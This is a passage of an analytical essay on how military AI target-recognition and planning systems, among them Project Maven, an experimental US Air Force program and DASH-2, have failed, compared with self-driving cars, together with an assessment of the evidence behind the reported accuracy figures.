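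People also mistake jets for missiles. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the carrier group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation also found a long pattern of equipment failures. The case shows that this error can happen even with a crew in charge, though the equipment failures make it hard to separate human error from machine error.

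### Right a quarter of the time

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program is the closest match to the cars' trouble with out-of-distribution inputs. Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed the result in 2021, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", although its confidence scores implied 90 per cent accuracy.

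An operator who relied on those scores would expect 10 mistakes in 100 identifications and get 75. A rule to hold fire whenever confidence fell below, say, 80 per cent would probably have caught few of those mistakes.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and said the Air Force should keep developing such software. His explanation is reasonable, but the right data on an enemy's missiles are hard to get. The article doesn't name the program, so it's hard to find out what became of it.

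### Maven in forest and snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, has a longer record. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines many sources of intelligence, including the results of the recognition algorithms. The accuracy figures below cover only recognition.

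Much of the public detail comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project and discussed it with The Wire China. Two reviews, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), recount more of her findings. A 2026 Air Force Times article gives Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024.

| Conditions | Reported result | Source |
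|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Overall, published in 2024 | About 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts | Air Force Times |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% accuracy | Air Force Times |

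The rows may not measure the same thing. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks, and the software marks 60 of them along with 60 rocks. It has found 60 per cent of the tanks, but only 50 per cent of its detections are tanks. "Accuracy" could refer to either figure. The comparison with analysts is also incomplete, because Air Force Times doesn't report how well they do in bad weather.

Even so, these failures fit brittleness well. Engineers had trained the algorithms largely on scenes of dusty ground, but in the Philippines the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine the software couldn't recognise objects in snow, or distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off. The second problem made it useless for judging whether an attack had succeeded, and a weapon with the same fault might waste ammunition on wrecks.

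The software's detection scores began to recover after the Americans collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the algorithms retrained. By May 2022, three months into the war, an American corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help. Kraus puts the number at 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. So armies can sometimes fix machine-learning software during a war, much as Waymo updates its taxis. But Manson stresses that retraining took time, a delay that matters most in the opening days of a conflict.

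Those totals include only the targets that people forwarded, so they don't show how often the software was right. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. If that rate held across 100 square kilometres, a person who spent ten seconds on each false detection would need almost three hours to reject them all. Software with this error rate can still save analysts a lot of work, but it would be disastrous in a weapon that attacked everything it detected.

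Maven has at times outperformed people. During one American raid, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike, while the software, run later on the same video, took less than a second. Recognition software could protect civilians in this way, but these two successes don't show how often it misses people.

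The benefit also depends on people continuing to check. One officer told Manson that he approved the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, and Manson warns that cross-checking is eroding. A rate of 5,000 targets a day is one every 17 seconds, but many people share the work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spends on each target.

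In 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary nevertheless ordered that Maven become a permanent, official programme with its own funding. Every US combatant command uses the platform, and NATO has acquired a version. The military is also developing weapons that would remove the human check. According to Kraus, these include a drone that selects and fires at targets at sea.

Recognising vessels at sea has also been difficult. Since 2023 the military has collected huge numbers of images of Chinese vessels, and it has shown General Caine an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But some boats have only one camera, and Manson reports that a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Tesla's camera-only cars have a similar weakness in glare and dust.

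### Old data and flawed plans

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. It also notes that critics of the campaign blamed targeting errors on overreliance on AI.

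The evidence for that explanation is weak in this case. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval installation and had once been inside its compound. Air Force Times reported that people briefed on the preliminary findings had told CNN the military took the coordinates from outdated intelligence. It also reported that former officials blamed humans, not AI. More than 120 members of Congress had asked whether Maven helped select the school, but they had received no official explanation when the article appeared.

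If those accounts are right, the closest equivalent on the road is a wrong map, like the one that led Cruise's robotaxi to reject a safe place to stop. A missile that flies accurately to its coordinates will hit whatever is there when it arrives. Better image recognition would help only if somebody used it to compare the target list with recent pictures.

AI planning software has produced a different kind of error. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, the software drew up plans of attack much faster than people could, but some weren't viable. In one example, which a general gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a plan assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Breaking Defense (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder for people to catch than absurd ones. The general expected later versions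 to make fewer of these errors and wanted people to keep making the decisions until then. The experiment supports Cummings's warning that AI will choose wrong plans, though a person could still correct these ones.

### Drone boats and Ukrainian drones

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain went into the water but was rescued.

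The collision resembles a Tesla running into a parked fire engine, but the video doesn't show whether the moving boat failed to detect the other one, detected it and responded wrongly, or was following a bad command. An anonymous source in the same Reuters report, published in Taiwan News, attributed both incidents to software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. If so, image recognition may have had nothing to do with either incident. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment.

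One of the few published figures on how well autonomous systems perform in combat comes from a manufacturer. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate how well their products work, so this low figure is more believable than a high one would be. But he gave no number of trials and didn't say how he counted a target.

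Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His account supports both the view that deliberate concealment makes recognition harder than it is on the road and the reply that autonomy can work in suitable conditions. With his company's drones and those of the other Ukrainian makers quoted in the article, a person still orders the final strike, partly to protect civilians. The missed targets therefore make a drone less useful but don't directly endanger anyone nearby. False detections would be more dangerous, but he gave no figure for them.

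### How good is the military evidence?

The NTSB published the labels that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg, the car's speed to a tenth of a mile per hour, and the rules that delayed its braking. The closest military equivalent, the British summary on the Tornado, gives the jet's altitude to the nearest foot and explains how each safeguard failed, but it doesn't list the Patriot's classification criteria or its successive readings of the jet's path. The British board deserves some trust because it criticised its own side, finding a fault in the Tornado and misleading instructions to British aircrew. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

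There is even less evidence about learned software. The Air Force trial is known from one general's remarks, and accounts of them differ. Air Force Times describes the 25 per cent as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", whereas the original article describes a test in which the program received data from a different sensor.

Maven's figures look better supported than they are, because several sources depend on the same reporting. Both reviews draw on Manson's book, and Bloomberg, which published the Pentagon's figures, is her employer. She interviewed hundreds of people, but the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, and Kraus wonders whether officials sometimes gave her a curated view. Nobody outside the programme can examine the test images or repeat the measurements the way researchers can with Waymo's published driving clips.

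These sources are enough to show that recognition software has failed badly when its surroundings changed. They can't show whether military software fails more often than a car's, because they don't report how many objects the military software examined or how difficult the scenes were. Secrecy could make the software look better or worse than it is, by hiding embarrassing failures or successes whose disclosure would help an enemy.

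Armed forces can publish detailed accident reports when they choose to, such as the 152-page Gettysburg investigation, but that report mainly describes failures by the crew and in its training. In other cases, it may be unclear for some time whether a machine or a person made the mistake. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that the suspect was a piloted fighter jet.
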